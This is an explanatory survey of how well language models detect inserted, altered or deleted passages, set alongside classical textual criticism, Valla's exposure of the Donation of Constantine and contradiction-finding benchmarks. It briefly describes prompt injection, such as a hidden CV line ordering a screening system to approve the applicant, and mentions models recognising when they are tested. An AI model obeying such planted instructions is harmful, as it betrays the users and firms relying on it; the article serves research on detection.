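# Can language models detect tampered passages in the documents they are given?

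## What counts as tampering and how detection is measured

A tampered passage is a part of a document where someone has added, altered or cut text without saying so. Language models often work from contracts, emails, web pages or program output that somebody else produced, and anyone who handles a document before it reaches the model can tamper with it. Editors of ancient texts have for centuries caught such passages by their contradictions, anachronisms and breaks in style. AI researchers have more recently begun to measure whether language models notice them too.

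The best-known case dates from March 2024, when the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude 3 Opus. Alex Albert, a prompt engineer there, wrote on X that Opus seemed to have detected a test, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it*. In this "needle in a haystack" test, testers hide one sentence in a long series of unrelated documents and ask a question that only that sentence answers. The hidden sentence named figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the most delicious pizza topping combination, and the other documents were about programming languages, startups and finding work you love. Opus quoted the sentence in its answer but added that it seemed "very out of place" and that somebody might have put it there as a joke or to test its attention.

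This is a single anecdote. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, which prints the whole reply, reports that Opus did this "in certain instances" but gives no count. It also reports that Opus retrieved the hidden sentence 99.4% of the time, but a model can retrieve a sentence on request without noticing that it doesn't belong. The set-up also made the sentence easier to notice. The testers had added the line "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:" to the prompt, which pointed Opus at a single sentence, and a sentence about pizza is very conspicuous among essays on startups. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often recognised that it was being tested, but a model can suspect a test because the whole situation looks artificial, without having spotted any particular passage.

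### What a model receives

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains the conversion. The application keeps a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. A template joins them into one sequence, usually with special tokens to mark where each turn starts, and the model continues that sequence. Documents, tool outputs and the model's own earlier replies go into the same sequence. The application sends those replies back as text and could edit them first. A developer can also write the opening of the model's next reply, a technique called prefill, and the model continues from there.

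Role markers show which slot a piece of text arrived in, but they don't prove who wrote it. Several people may have handled a contract before the user attached it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions. On this account, defences merely add that distinction on top.

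There is a mathematical version of this point in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026). Suppose that a piece of text is equally likely to come from a trusted or an untrusted source, and that a guesser sees only the model's internal representation of it. The best possible guesser then errs with probability

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. A given token enters the model as the same list of numbers whoever typed it, so at that stage the distributions overlap and the error cannot reach zero. For the later representations, which also depend on context, the proof needs a further assumption. What the theorem excludes is perfection. At a distance of 0.98 the error would be only 1%, so the result leaves plenty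 of room for good guessing.

Current models often confuse pasted text with the user's own words, even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) asked 20 models to edit pasted text that had a stray comment from the user on the line below it. When the comment was "I barely slept last night", DeepSeek V4 Pro added a sleepless night to the technical post it was editing. Error rates ranged from 7.7% to 66.7% across models. An extra blank line helped no model significantly. Explicit markers around the pasted text helped 19 of the 20, cutting the rate from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol.

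Labels also have limited influence. When *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed conflicting instructions inside realistic text, 25 of 26 model configurations followed the later instruction more than half the time. A model therefore has to judge whether a passage is genuine largely from what it says and how it fits its context.

### Kinds of change and what they are for

Someone could tamper with a supply contract that requires payment within 30 days by inserting a new clause, changing "30" to "90", or deleting the penalty for late payment. A reader can compare the inserted clause with the clauses around it. The changed number sits in an otherwise genuine sentence and may not contradict anything unless the contract states the deadline twice. The deletion leaves no words to examine, though it may leave a later reference to the missing text, such as "the penalty in clause 9".

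Models find deletions much harder to detect than insertions, even when they have the original document. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Answers were scored by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the changes and raises few false alarms. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2%. When the researchers inserted lines instead, the three models they tried scored close to 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. Performance on omissions was 56.9% lower on average.

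They explain this by attention, the mechanism by which a model looks back over earlier tokens, since a gap contains no tokens to attend to. In support of this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers put a visible placeholder wherever a line was missing. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better, but later work has found the same asymmetry. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a model that reviewed clinical notes as a whole and passed a version lacking a fact from the consultation. A procedure that checked the facts one at a time identified the missing one.

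Someone who tampers with a text may want the model to believe something false or to do something. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI agents on security tasks, includes traps of both kinds. Some are meant to make the agent follow an instruction, while others fabricate evidence or push it towards a wrong hypothesis. Planting instructions is known as prompt injection. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. Such a line is unusual in a way that a detector could catch, because CVs do not normally give their readers orders, whereas a false claim can look like every other sentence in the document. The two aims can also overlap. If someone changes the account number on an invoice, they have added no instruction, but an agent that pays invoices will send the money to the wrong place.

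### Four abilities that come apart

"Can the model spot tampering?" covers at least four questions, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

Detection means saying whether a document contains a tampered passage. Researchers usually measure it in alerted tests, in which the prompt warns the model that somebody may have changed the text. This warning leads the model to look for tampering, which an ordinary user would not mention.

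Localisation means identifying which passage was tampered with. *PromptLocate* (2025) points out that finding the planted text helps investigators trace whoever planted it, and lets the system recover the clean remainder and finish its task. The difficulty depends on the kind of change. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), Napa, Singh and colleagues changed one step in a model's written-out reasoning, told the model what kind of change had been made, and asked where it was. On questions from a general-knowledge and science benchmark, the four models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. For a deleted or paraphrased step, every model's accuracy was in the low single digits.

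A third ability is remarking on a change unasked, as Opus did with the pizza sentence. Only an unalerted test can measure it. For *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave 14 models a conversation that they might have tampered with and asked them simply to continue it. Other models then graded each continuation, for instance by whether it carried on naively, asked to verify something or corrected an error. The same study scored detection and localisation separately, and the ranking of the models on localisation roughly reversed their ranking on detection. A single "tampering awareness" score would have hidden that. (Measured rates of unprompted remarks, most of them low, come chiefly from work on models' own earlier messages and reasoning.)

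Finally, a model may avoid being misled without saying anything about tampering. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced the word "the" with a random word while a model was writing its answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra without mentioning the substitution. Cetoli therefore labels separately whether the model answers correctly, whether it remarks that a word is out of place, and whether it explicitly states that somebody swapped a word. In the pizza reply, by contrast, Opus voiced doubts about the sentence but still gave it as the answer.

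*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) uses a "drift rate" to measure how often false passages in search results mislead an agent. The drift rate is the share of the agent's verdicts that are wrong, excluding cases in which it declines to give one. This is fair to a cautious agent, but it means the rate can depend on very few answers. An agent that abstains on 99 questions and gets the hundredth wrong has a drift rate of 100%. The rate also includes mistakes the agent would have made with clean passages, so it needs to be compared with the result of a run on clean passages.

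### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall is the share of tampered passages that a detector finds. It is easy to inflate. On AbsenceBench, as Fu and colleagues note, a model could reach perfect recall by copying out the entire original, since every missing line would be somewhere in its answer. Hence the need for precision, the share of a detector's flags that are right. With one line in ten missing, the copying trick has a precision of about 10% and an F1 of about 18%. (Mixtral-8x7B, the weakest model they tested, scored 4.9% on poems and would have done better by copying.)

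The false positive rate is the share of untouched documents or passages that the detector flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detector's accuracy on tampered items and on untouched ones. A detector that flags everything gets 100% of the tampered items right and 0% of the untouched ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. Ordinary accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when a test contains equal numbers of tampered and untouched items, as with the yes-or-no questions that Napa and colleagues asked their models.

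Tampered documents are presumably rare outside tests, which makes a flag less likely to be correct. Suppose a firm screens 100,000 documents, of which 100 contain a tampered passage, using a detector with 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On average, the detector would flag 60 tampered documents and 999 untampered ones, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
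|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Untouched | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,059 | 98,941 | 100,000 |

The detector correctly flags 60 documents and wrongly flags 999, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is under 6%, even though its balanced accuracy is 79.5%. On a test set split evenly between tampered and untouched documents, the same detector would have a precision of about 98%, because a much larger share of the documents would be tampered.

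Better recall would barely improve precision here. If a detector caught all 100 tampered documents with the same false positive rate, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while leaving recall at 60% would raise precision to about 38%. Even the original detector is useful for review, since a person can read 1,059 documents far more easily than 100,000, but it would be a poor basis for an assistant that interrupted its user at every flag.

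The same arithmetic applies to real checkers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models detect fabricated references in bibliographies, a problem related to tampering in which precision is calculated the same way. GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the fabrications but wrongly flagged 41.1% of the genuine entries. If 2% of references were fabricated, only 4.0% of its flags would be correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the genuine entries, so about 16% of its flags would be correct at the same 2% rate. The paper concludes that the false positive rate is the main obstacle to using such checkers in practice.

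A detector can have a good summary score and still raise mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen attacked run above a randomly chosen clean one about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs and an alarm threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision, the share of alerts that are true, was 11.7% if all the clean runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were easy to mistake for attacks.

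*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of detectors for planted instructions, recommends reporting the share of planted instructions a detector catches at a fixed, low false positive rate. That figure may not carry over to another setting, because the format of attack-free text alone changed how often the detectors raised false alarms.

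## How textual critics find passages inserted by a later hand

Almost no ancient author's own manuscript survives. Editors of Greek and Latin literature work from copies of copies, most of them made many centuries after the author died, and any scribe or reader could have added something. Textual critics call such an addition an interpolation. An editor who looks for interpolations can mistakenly print a line that the author never wrote or cut one that the author did.

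### How insertions get into a text

Many interpolations began as notes in the margin. Scribes who noticed that they had skipped a line added it in the margin, where readers also wrote comments. The next scribe sometimes mistook a comment for a skipped line and copied it into the text. According to the University of Helsinki's *Interpolation*, an entry in an online lexicon of manuscript studies, a scribe might copy a note next to the words it explained or instead of them. *Interpolation* (2026), a chapter in an Oxford handbook, lists other sources: headings, parallel passages that a reader had jotted down and, in plays, material from later revivals.

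The Latinist Richard Tarrant classified interpolations in Latin poetry by what the readers who made them were trying to do. *Interpolation Hunting in Senecan Tragedy, Ovid, and Horace*, by Stephen Heyworth, summarises the three categories as correcting the text, annotating it and collaborating with its author.

Some inserted lines were meant as corrections. In the *Ars Poetica*, Horace compares mediocre poetry to out-of-tune music, thick perfume and badly flavoured poppy seeds at a pleasant dinner. The comparison has no verb of its own until line 376, where these things "offend" because the dinner could have gone on without them. Heyworth thinks a reader who felt the lack of a verb supplied one, then added the reason to fill the line.

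Line 97 of Seneca's *Agamemnon* may have begun as a marginal note. The chorus sings that storms beat tall towers, lightning strikes high hills, and larger bodies are more exposed to disease. The last claim is false, since disease threatens bodies of every size. Heyworth suggests that somebody may have summarized the passage in the margin as "larger bodies are exposed", and that "to diseases" was added later to fit the meter.

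Collaboration is harder to spot because the reader is trying to write as the author would. In the same play Clytemnestra lists the crimes of a faithless wife, a stepmother and a girl burning with disloyal passion, leaving the audience to guess who the women are. Line 120 then adds that the girl was fleeing the kingdom of Phasis in a Thessalian boat, so she can only be Medea. Heyworth thinks a reader worked out who she was and added the line to identify her. *Interpolation and/as Interpretation in the Early Manuscript Tradition of Dante's Commedia* (Clarke, 2025) gives Tarrant's finer division of such lines into those that smooth a transition or fill a gap in the argument, those that extend or heighten a point, and those that add weight to a conclusion.

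Clarke's own examples come from Dante. Two manuscripts have three extra lines just before the end of *Inferno* XXI, which make it clearer that the travellers are moving on to the next ditch of hell. Six manuscripts have an eighteen-line addition to *Inferno* XXXIII in which a new character talks with Dante. Such additions are rare in this poem, and Clarke suggests its metre is one reason. Each group of three lines shares a rhyme with the next, so anyone who inserts lines has to fit them into the chain of rhymes.

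Some insertions are also fraudulent, particularly in legal documents, where a sentence may secure someone land or office. But *Establishing the text 3* (Tarrant, 2016) opens with a warning from the historian Ronald Syme that the word "forgery" suggests criminal intent, which many literary impostors never had. This matters to an editor because a line can be inauthentic even if nobody had a motive to deceive.

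### Comparing the copies

External evidence comes from comparing copies. If only some copies contain a line, a scribe either added it to an ancestor of the copies that have it or dropped it from an ancestor of the copies that lack it. A line that appears in different places in different copies is more suspicious, because it may have started as a marginal note that scribes inserted into the text at different points. This isn't proof, since a scribe may also skip a genuine line and write it in the margin, and the next scribe may put it back in the wrong place.

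Ovid's account of the great flood in the *Metamorphoses* has a passage with both symptoms. A wolf swims among the sheep, and then "the waves carry tawny lions, the waves carry tigers". Three manuscripts lack the clauses about lions and tigers. The oldest source for the passage, an anthology in Berne, has them in reverse order as a separate line further down. Seneca quoted the clause about the wolf in the first century, but one important manuscript of his book lacks the clause about lions, and his comment on the line mentions only sheep and wolves. Heyworth is tempted to conclude that a reader added both clauses.

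Heyworth also notes that a scribe could have left the clauses out by accident. The Latin words for "sheep" and "tigers", *oves* and *tigres*, end in the same letters. A scribe who had just copied the first could have looked back at the page and continued from the second, skipping exactly these two clauses. Heyworth still leans towards a later insertion because the clauses repeat each other and have none of the paradox of a wolf swimming peacefully among sheep.

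The manuscript of Seneca that lacks the lions also shows why editors don't simply count copies. A little later in the same chapter, it has about four lines of Ovid that every other manuscript of Seneca omits. But this twelfth-century copy, now in Geneva, is the only source for one half of the tradition at this point, and all the others belong to the other half. Editors trying to establish the earliest recoverable text therefore have one witness for the lines and one against. Heyworth thinks a medieval scribe lost the lines, since they are just as grand as the ones around them and Seneca was praising grandeur.

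Editors work out such family trees from shared mistakes. Two scribes can easily arrive at the same correct word independently, but they are unlikely to make the same series of odd errors. If 98 of 100 copies share such a series, they probably all go back to one faulty copy, and together they count as one witness to what came before it. The method works less well when scribes consulted several copies at once. Heyworth suspects that the lions got into most manuscripts of Seneca this way, when someone took them from a copy of Ovid that already had them.

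When copies have a longer and a shorter version of a passage, a traditional rule is to prefer the shorter. Johann Jakob Griesbach set it out in his 1796 edition of the Greek New Testament, reasoning that scribes were more likely to add words than to omit them. He made exceptions, such as where similar endings could have led a scribe to skip words. Maurice Robinson (2001), in *New Testament Textual Criticism*, disputes Griesbach's premise, arguing that scribes did not keep expanding their texts and often shortened them, by accident or to remove a difficulty.

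Robinson has a stake in this as an editor of the Byzantine text, the form found in most medieval Greek manuscripts, which tends to be longer than other forms. But James Royse, who does not share that preference, supported part of the objection in *Scribal Habits in Early Greek New Testament Papyri* (2008). In all six of the early papyri he studied, the scribes left words out more often than they added them. Most of these omissions were short, so the rule is a poor guide when only a word or phrase is missing. The case for it is stronger when the difference is a whole sentence and nothing in the nearby text would have caused a scribe to skip it by accident.

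### Signs within the text

If every copy contains a suspect line, an editor can only judge from the text itself whether it was inserted. The usual signs are contradiction, a broken train of thought, anachronism, vocabulary foreign to the author and a motive for the insertion, though all of these can mislead. Tarrant regards deleting such a line as a form of conjecture, comparable to printing a word that no manuscript contains, and thinks the critic needs an especially strong case for it.

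When a line seems to break a train of thought, critics can test it by removing it and seeing whether the lines around it connect. In Seneca's *Agamemnon*, the nurse tells Clytemnestra to remember the children she had with her husband. Clytemnestra answers that she remembers her daughter's wedding torches, meaning the sham wedding at which Agamemnon had the girl sacrificed. Line 159 continues "and my son-in-law Achilles", followed by a remark that someone, it's unclear who, "showed loyalty to a mother". The nurse then replies that "she" bought an end to the fleet's delay. Without line 159, "she" directly follows the mention of the daughter, which is enough for Heyworth to reject the line as an insertion. Tarrant, in an earlier commentary, had noticed the same abruptness but attributed it to Seneca compressing too much.

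Critics have to judge an anachronism by what the author could have known, which may be more than the characters could. Ovid writes that the raven was once as white as the geese that would one day save the Capitol with their cries. The story takes place long before Rome existed, but Ovid wrote long after the geese were said to have saved the Capitol. Heyworth takes the anachronism as deliberate, and finds a similar jump forward in time in the Greek poem that Ovid was imitating.

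Critics can catch careless interpolators by their vocabulary, but this method misses skilled ones. One of the extra lines in *Inferno* XXI contains *temensa*, "fear", a word that Dante used only twice, both times in the *Purgatorio*. This is weak evidence of interpolation, because an author may use a word early and then not again for a while. Other interpolators borrowed whole phrases. In one of Horace's satires, a line about "the other men to whom Old Comedy belongs" closely resembles a line in a later satire of the same book. Heyworth believes that a reader reworked the later line to make the earlier one. If so, an editor looking for un-Horatian language would have found nothing wrong.

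### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

The most famous use of these methods was on the Donation of Constantine, a document with large political consequences. In it, the emperor Constantine, who ruled from 306 to 337, grants Pope Sylvester and his successors Rome, Italy and the western provinces. At least ten popes cited it. The Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla attacked it as a forgery in 1440, in a work that Christopher Coleman translated as *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922). Nicholas of Cusa had made part of the same case some seven years earlier, and Reginald Pecock reached the same conclusion independently in England, as *Reginald Pecock and Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (2019) describes. Valla was not neutral, since he was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in conflict with the pope over Italian territory.

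Valla read the Donation in Gratian's *Decretum*, a twelfth-century collection of church law. He therefore had to show both that Gratian hadn't included it and that Constantine hadn't issued it.

On Gratian he began with external evidence. The Donation, he wrote, is not "found in any of the oldest copies of the Decretum". It also interrupts the argument at the point where it stands, whereas Gratian would have put it with his discussion of a later emperor's agreement with the papacy. And it conflicts with other parts of the collection. Valla's example is a letter by Sylvester's predecessor, Pope Melchiades, in which Constantine has already made his gifts, and they amount to a palace and some estates. (That letter later proved to be spurious too. It could still show what Gratian had accepted, but not what Constantine had done.)

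The chapters in question have the heading *Palea*. Valla reports a theory that this was the interpolator's name, and enjoys that it is also Latin for "straw". According to a note in Hanover College's online edition of Coleman's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*, the word's meaning here is unknown, but scholars believe that most chapters with this heading began as marginal notes and entered the text later. So Valla was probably right about the insertion, which seems to have happened in the most common way.

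None of this proved that the Donation was a forgery. It had circulated in another collection since the mid-ninth century, about three hundred years before Gratian, and someone could have added a genuine decree to the *Decretum* late. So Valla examined the document's own wording.

In the Donation of Constantine, the emperor announces that he has made his decision together with his "satraps", the senate and the people. Satraps were Persian governors, and Valla asks, "Whoever heard of satraps being mentioned in the councils of the Romans?" Wolfram Brandes checked this in an appendix to Johannes Fried's *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini* (2007) and found one marginal exception. Some Armenian territories on the eastern frontier were satrapies until the emperor Justinian abolished that status in 536, but there were certainly no satraps at Constantine's court.

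The mention of Constantinople is a more serious mistake. The decree gives Rome supremacy over four other great bishoprics, including Constantinople, but its supposed date is a few days after Constantine's baptism, when the city was still Byzantium. Valla writes that it was not yet a bishopric, "nor named Constantinople, nor founded, nor planned". He also points out that the forger contradicts himself, because towards the end of the decree Constantine declares that he intends to build a city in his own name in the East.

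Valla also used the document's Latin as evidence. For "we decree that they should use", the forger wrote *decernimus quod uti debeant*, where educated Latin has *decernimus ut utantur*. Valla recognised the construction because uneducated people still spoke and wrote like that in his own day. This is a better argument than his many complaints about style, because it ties the wording to a period. He could compare the document with the work of Lactantius, a Christian author of Constantine's time, so his standard of fourth-century Latin didn't come from the document under suspicion.

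Valla also checked the Donation against outside evidence. Its preface cites a life of Sylvester as its source, but Valla said he had seen thousands of copies and never found the grant in any of them. He owned coins of Constantine and later emperors, and asked where the popes' coins were if they had ruled Rome.

Not everything Valla attacked was the forger's work. The historian Imre Boba notes that Valla's own copy has never been found, but that its text resembles the most corrupt versions of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. A comparison with the standard text of the *Decretum* supports this, and shows two places where Valla was mocking a copyist's error. He makes fun of a Roman people who are already "subject to the government of the Roman church", where the standard text has "glorious Rome". He is scandalised that the emperor's household includes *concubitores*, "bedfellows", where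 the standard text has *excubitores*, "guards". He also found it absurd for an emperor to speak of his own "clemency" and "serenity", though the laws of later Roman emperors are full of such phrases.

There is still good evidence that the Donation is a forgery despite these errors, because the satraps and Constantinople also appear in the standard text. The errors show that a critic can be right about a document while being wrong about much of the evidence.

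Establishing who wrote it has proved much harder. Coleman points to expressions typical of the papal chancery, such as *retro*, which normally means "back", applied to the future, and favours Rome under Pope Paul I (757–767). Fried argues for the Frankish kingdom around 833, and replies that a forger who had read the popes' letters could have picked up their phrases. The word "satraps" rules out the fourth century but doesn't settle whether the text dates from the eighth or the ninth. Coleman counts it as a sign of Roman origin. Brandes found only two uses of the word in papal texts of the period, both for the followers of Lombard rulers. Since the Lombards were Rome's chief enemies, he doubts that a papal clerk would have described Constantine's court that way.

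### A passage still in dispute

Scholars have not settled whether Paul wrote verses 14:34–35 of his first letter to the Corinthians. The verses tell women to keep silent in church and to ask their husbands any questions at home.

Gordon Fee's 1987 commentary, *The First Epistle to the Corinthians*, makes the best-known case that a later hand inserted 1 Corinthians 14:34–35, which tells women to be silent in church. A few manuscripts, mostly from the Latin West, place these verses after verse 40, at the end of the chapter. Fee argued that they began as a note in the margin, which scribes then copied into the text at two different points. The verses also interrupt a discussion of prophecy, and they appeal to "the law" without quoting it, which is unusual for Paul. They seem to contradict chapter 11, where Paul tells women to cover their heads when they pray or prophesy, and so assumes that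 they speak. A reader might have added the verses to make the letter agree with 1 Timothy, which forbids women to teach.

However, every known manuscript of the passage contains the verses, including a papyrus from around the year 200, so if someone added them, it happened very early. Curt Niccum (1997), in *The Voice of the Manuscripts on the Silence of Women*, argued that the manuscripts with the unusual order are closely related. Two of the three main Greek ones are nearly identical, and the third shares an ancestor with them. Their agreement may therefore go back to one editor who moved the verses because they seemed to interrupt. The Greek verbs for keeping silent and being subject both occur in the verses just before, which could mean either that Paul wrote the whole passage or that a reader borrowed his words.

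The contradiction with chapter 11 also depends on interpretation. Some scholars think Paul was only forbidding women from judging prophecies aloud. Others think he was quoting the Corinthians' opinion in order to reject it in the next verse.

More recent work has concentrated on Codex Vaticanus, a fourth-century Bible. Philip Payne argued in *Vaticanus Distigme-obelos Symbols Marking Added Text* (2017) that two dots and a bar in the margin beside these verses were a scribe's sign for an addition, which would be evidence of a copy without the verses. Jan Krans replied in *Paragraphos, Not Obelos, in Codex Vaticanus* (2019) that the bar is the manuscript's ordinary paragraph mark and is unrelated to the dots. If Krans is right, the external case rests mainly on the displaced verses, which a single editor could have moved. The internal case is stronger only for readers who find the other interpretations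 of the passage forced.

### Cutting too much

Critics who look hard for interpolations tend to find them. In his 1834 edition of Horace's *Odes*, the Dutch scholar Petrus Hofman Peerlkamp condemned hundreds of lines because they fell short of the standard he expected of Horace. Most of the odes are in four-line stanzas, so an editor can easily remove one without damaging the metre. Few of his deletions are still accepted. Tarrant describes a wider pattern, in which the excesses of the nineteenth century provoked an equally extreme aversion to the idea of interpolation.

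Peerlkamp's method was circular. A critic who deletes every weak stanza will be left with a Horace who never wrote a weak stanza, and can then cite this as a reason for the deletions. The same can happen with word counts. If an author uses a certain conjunction in ten lines out of a thousand, and a critic cuts six of them for other reasons, the conjunction then looks rare and the remaining four lines come under suspicion. Once those are cut too, the critic can truthfully report that the conjunction never occurs in the text they accept as genuine.

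Careful critics run the same risk. Heyworth rejects line 610 of the *Agamemnon* partly because it is the only line in its metre in two of the play's choral songs. He also rejects the only such line in a similar part of Seneca's *Oedipus*. Both deletions rest on other arguments too, but each makes the other line look more isolated than it was. After removing line 376 of the *Ars Poetica*, he notices that the text would also read well without line 375, and remarks that this kind of reasoning opens the way to "an infinity of editorial pruning". An added line may also be the original author's own. Tarrant suggested that the first reader to add "collaborative" lines to the *Metamorphoses* may have been Ovid.

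Critics can avoid circular reasoning by taking their standard from passages that nobody needs to alter. Horace's ode 4.8 praises the Scipio who defeated Hannibal, and one of its lines seems to credit him with burning Carthage, which a different Scipio did more than fifty years later. That line also lacks a word break that the metre requires. The ode has 34 lines, while in modern editions each of the other 102 odes has a number of lines divisible by four. This rule holds without exception only if lines are cut from 4.8, but the evidence for it comes from the other poems. Many editors accept that something is wrong with the ode, though they disagree about which lines to remove.

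Roman law provided a much larger test. In 533 the emperor Justinian issued the *Digest*, a huge collection of extracts from jurists who had mostly lived three or more centuries earlier. He had told his compilers to cut and correct what they found, and he announced afterwards that they had made many important changes. Scholars therefore knew that the text had been altered, but not where, because nearly all the original books are lost.

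From the 1880s, scholars of Roman law searched the *Digest*, Justinian's compilation of classical jurists' writings, for passages his compilers had inserted. Some, notably Gerhard Beseler, listed words and constructions that they believed no classical jurist could have used, and treated each occurrence as a sign of a later hand. An index of the alleged insertions eventually ran to several volumes. In the second half of the twentieth century, most specialists came to reject a large share of them. The critics had assumed that the jurists all wrote the same pure Latin, though Ulpian, who wrote more of the *Digest* than anyone else, came from Tyre, in the Greek-speaking East. They had also mistaken disagreements between jurists, or clumsy abridgement, for changes in the law. And because they attributed every occurrence of a listed word to Justinian's compilers, they could not count any occurrence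 in the classical texts as evidence against the lists.

The identifications that lasted had evidence beyond the wording of the passage. Each extract in the *Digest* carries its author's name and the number of the book it came from. Otto Lenel used these in the 1880s to reconstruct the order of topics in the lost works. He noticed that some extracts about *pignus*, an ordinary pledge, came from books where the jurists were discussing *fiducia*, an older kind of security in which the debtor handed over ownership until he had paid. *Fiducia* no longer existed in Justinian's day, so the compilers had replaced the word, but they left the book numbers as they were.

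## Contradictions within a single document

A contradiction within a document shows that at least one of its statements is wrong, and a reader can find it without other copies or any knowledge of the author's style. Lorenzo Valla, for example, needed only the text of the Donation of Constantine to see that its forger had contradicted himself about Constantinople. Researchers can easily create contradictions by changing one of two matching statements, and they have built several tests of whether language models notice them.

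### How a search for contradictions works

*Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (Kumar, Vidyaratne et al., 2026) gives the example of a corporate safety policy whose first sentence makes certification mandatory "for all frontline operational staff". Two sentences later, the policy "permits voluntary participation for non-supervisory personnel".

To find this conflict, a checker would first extract the claims from the text and pair those about the same thing, here the rules on certification. It would then test whether both claims in a pair can be true. These two can't if some frontline staff are not supervisors, because those staff would have to be certified and would also be free to decline. Finally, the checker would report the two spans for a person to review.

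Pairing is what makes long documents hard. A document with *n* claims contains

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs, which grows roughly with the square of *n*. A report with 1,000 claims has 499,500 pairs, and one with 2,000 claims has 1,999,000, so twice the length means four times the comparisons. Even a test that wrongly saw a conflict in only one pair out of 10,000 would raise about 50 false alarms on the shorter report. A checker can save work by comparing only claims about the same subject, but then it has to recognise the subject under different names.

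Some contradictions involve more than two claims. A school district's enrolment table might give a total of 5,155 pupils above rows that add up to 5,208. No two numbers in the table conflict, so a checker can find the error only by adding up all the rows.

In most tests, researchers simply give a language model the whole document and ask for contradictions, leaving it to carry out these steps however it can. Kumar and colleagues isolated a later part of the task. They told models that a short passage contained a conflict and asked which of 11 kinds it was, such as numerical, temporal or a clash between rules. A small model that they had trained for the purpose chose correctly 61.9% of the time, against 9.1% for random guessing. Its accuracy improved when it also received the two conflicting claims, and improved more when these were the correct claims than when software had picked them out.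 Some kinds of conflict remained difficult even then. A model can therefore fail because it has not found the right two claims, or because it has them and misunderstands how they conflict. (Language models wrote all of these passages, which had a median length of about 87 words, so real filings may behave differently.)

### The FIND benchmark

Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, tested models on much longer, real documents. Their benchmark, FIND, contains 500 documents, and financial experts inserted an inconsistency into each. Of these documents, 125 are for development and 375 for testing. The median length is 35,000 tokens, or about 60 pages, and a quarter of the documents exceed 78,000 tokens. Each inconsistency took two hours on average to create, annotate and review.

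This is an alerted test, because the model is told to list every inconsistency in the document, quote the conflicting passages and explain why they conflict. A second model, GPT-4.1, then judges whether any item on the list matches the inconsistency that the expert inserted. The main score therefore measures recall, and a model gets credit only if it locates the inserted inconsistency. When the researchers compared GPT-4.1's judgments with their own on 200 responses, the two almost always agreed.

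GPT-5 did best of the 11 models in the original study, finding 64% of the inserted inconsistencies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. Kensho, the company that built the benchmark, later reported 76% for GPT-5.5 and 67% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in a post titled *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026).

| Source | Mean length (tokens) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
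|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| S&P reports on pending bond deals | 12,000 | 71% | 67% | 83% |
| Quarterly company filings | 63,000 | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 45% | 52% | 63% |
| Local governments' bond disclosures | 123,000 | 40% | 43% | 60% |
| Average | 63,000 | 61% | 64% | 76% |

Scores generally fall as documents get longer. Using a regression that controlled for the source of the document and the type of error, Lovering and colleagues estimated that each additional 10,000 tokens was associated with a drop of 2.6 percentage points in the chance of finding an error, for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a correlation, and longer documents may also be harder in ways the regression did not capture. Length is also not the only factor, since GPT-5 did better on the company filings than on the much shorter bond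 reports.

Detection also varies by type of error. GPT-5 found 68% of the numerical inconsistencies, such as wrong totals, and 70% of the conceptual ones, such as a filing that classed revenue expected after more than a year as a short-term liability. It found only 54% of the structural ones, where expected information is missing or a reference leads to the wrong place. In one labour report, for instance, a paragraph about part-time work refers the reader to a table about occupations. The gap was wider for weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4 found 45% of the numerical errors and 23% of the structural ones. Deletions are therefore likely to be harder to catch, because they often leave only a dangling reference.

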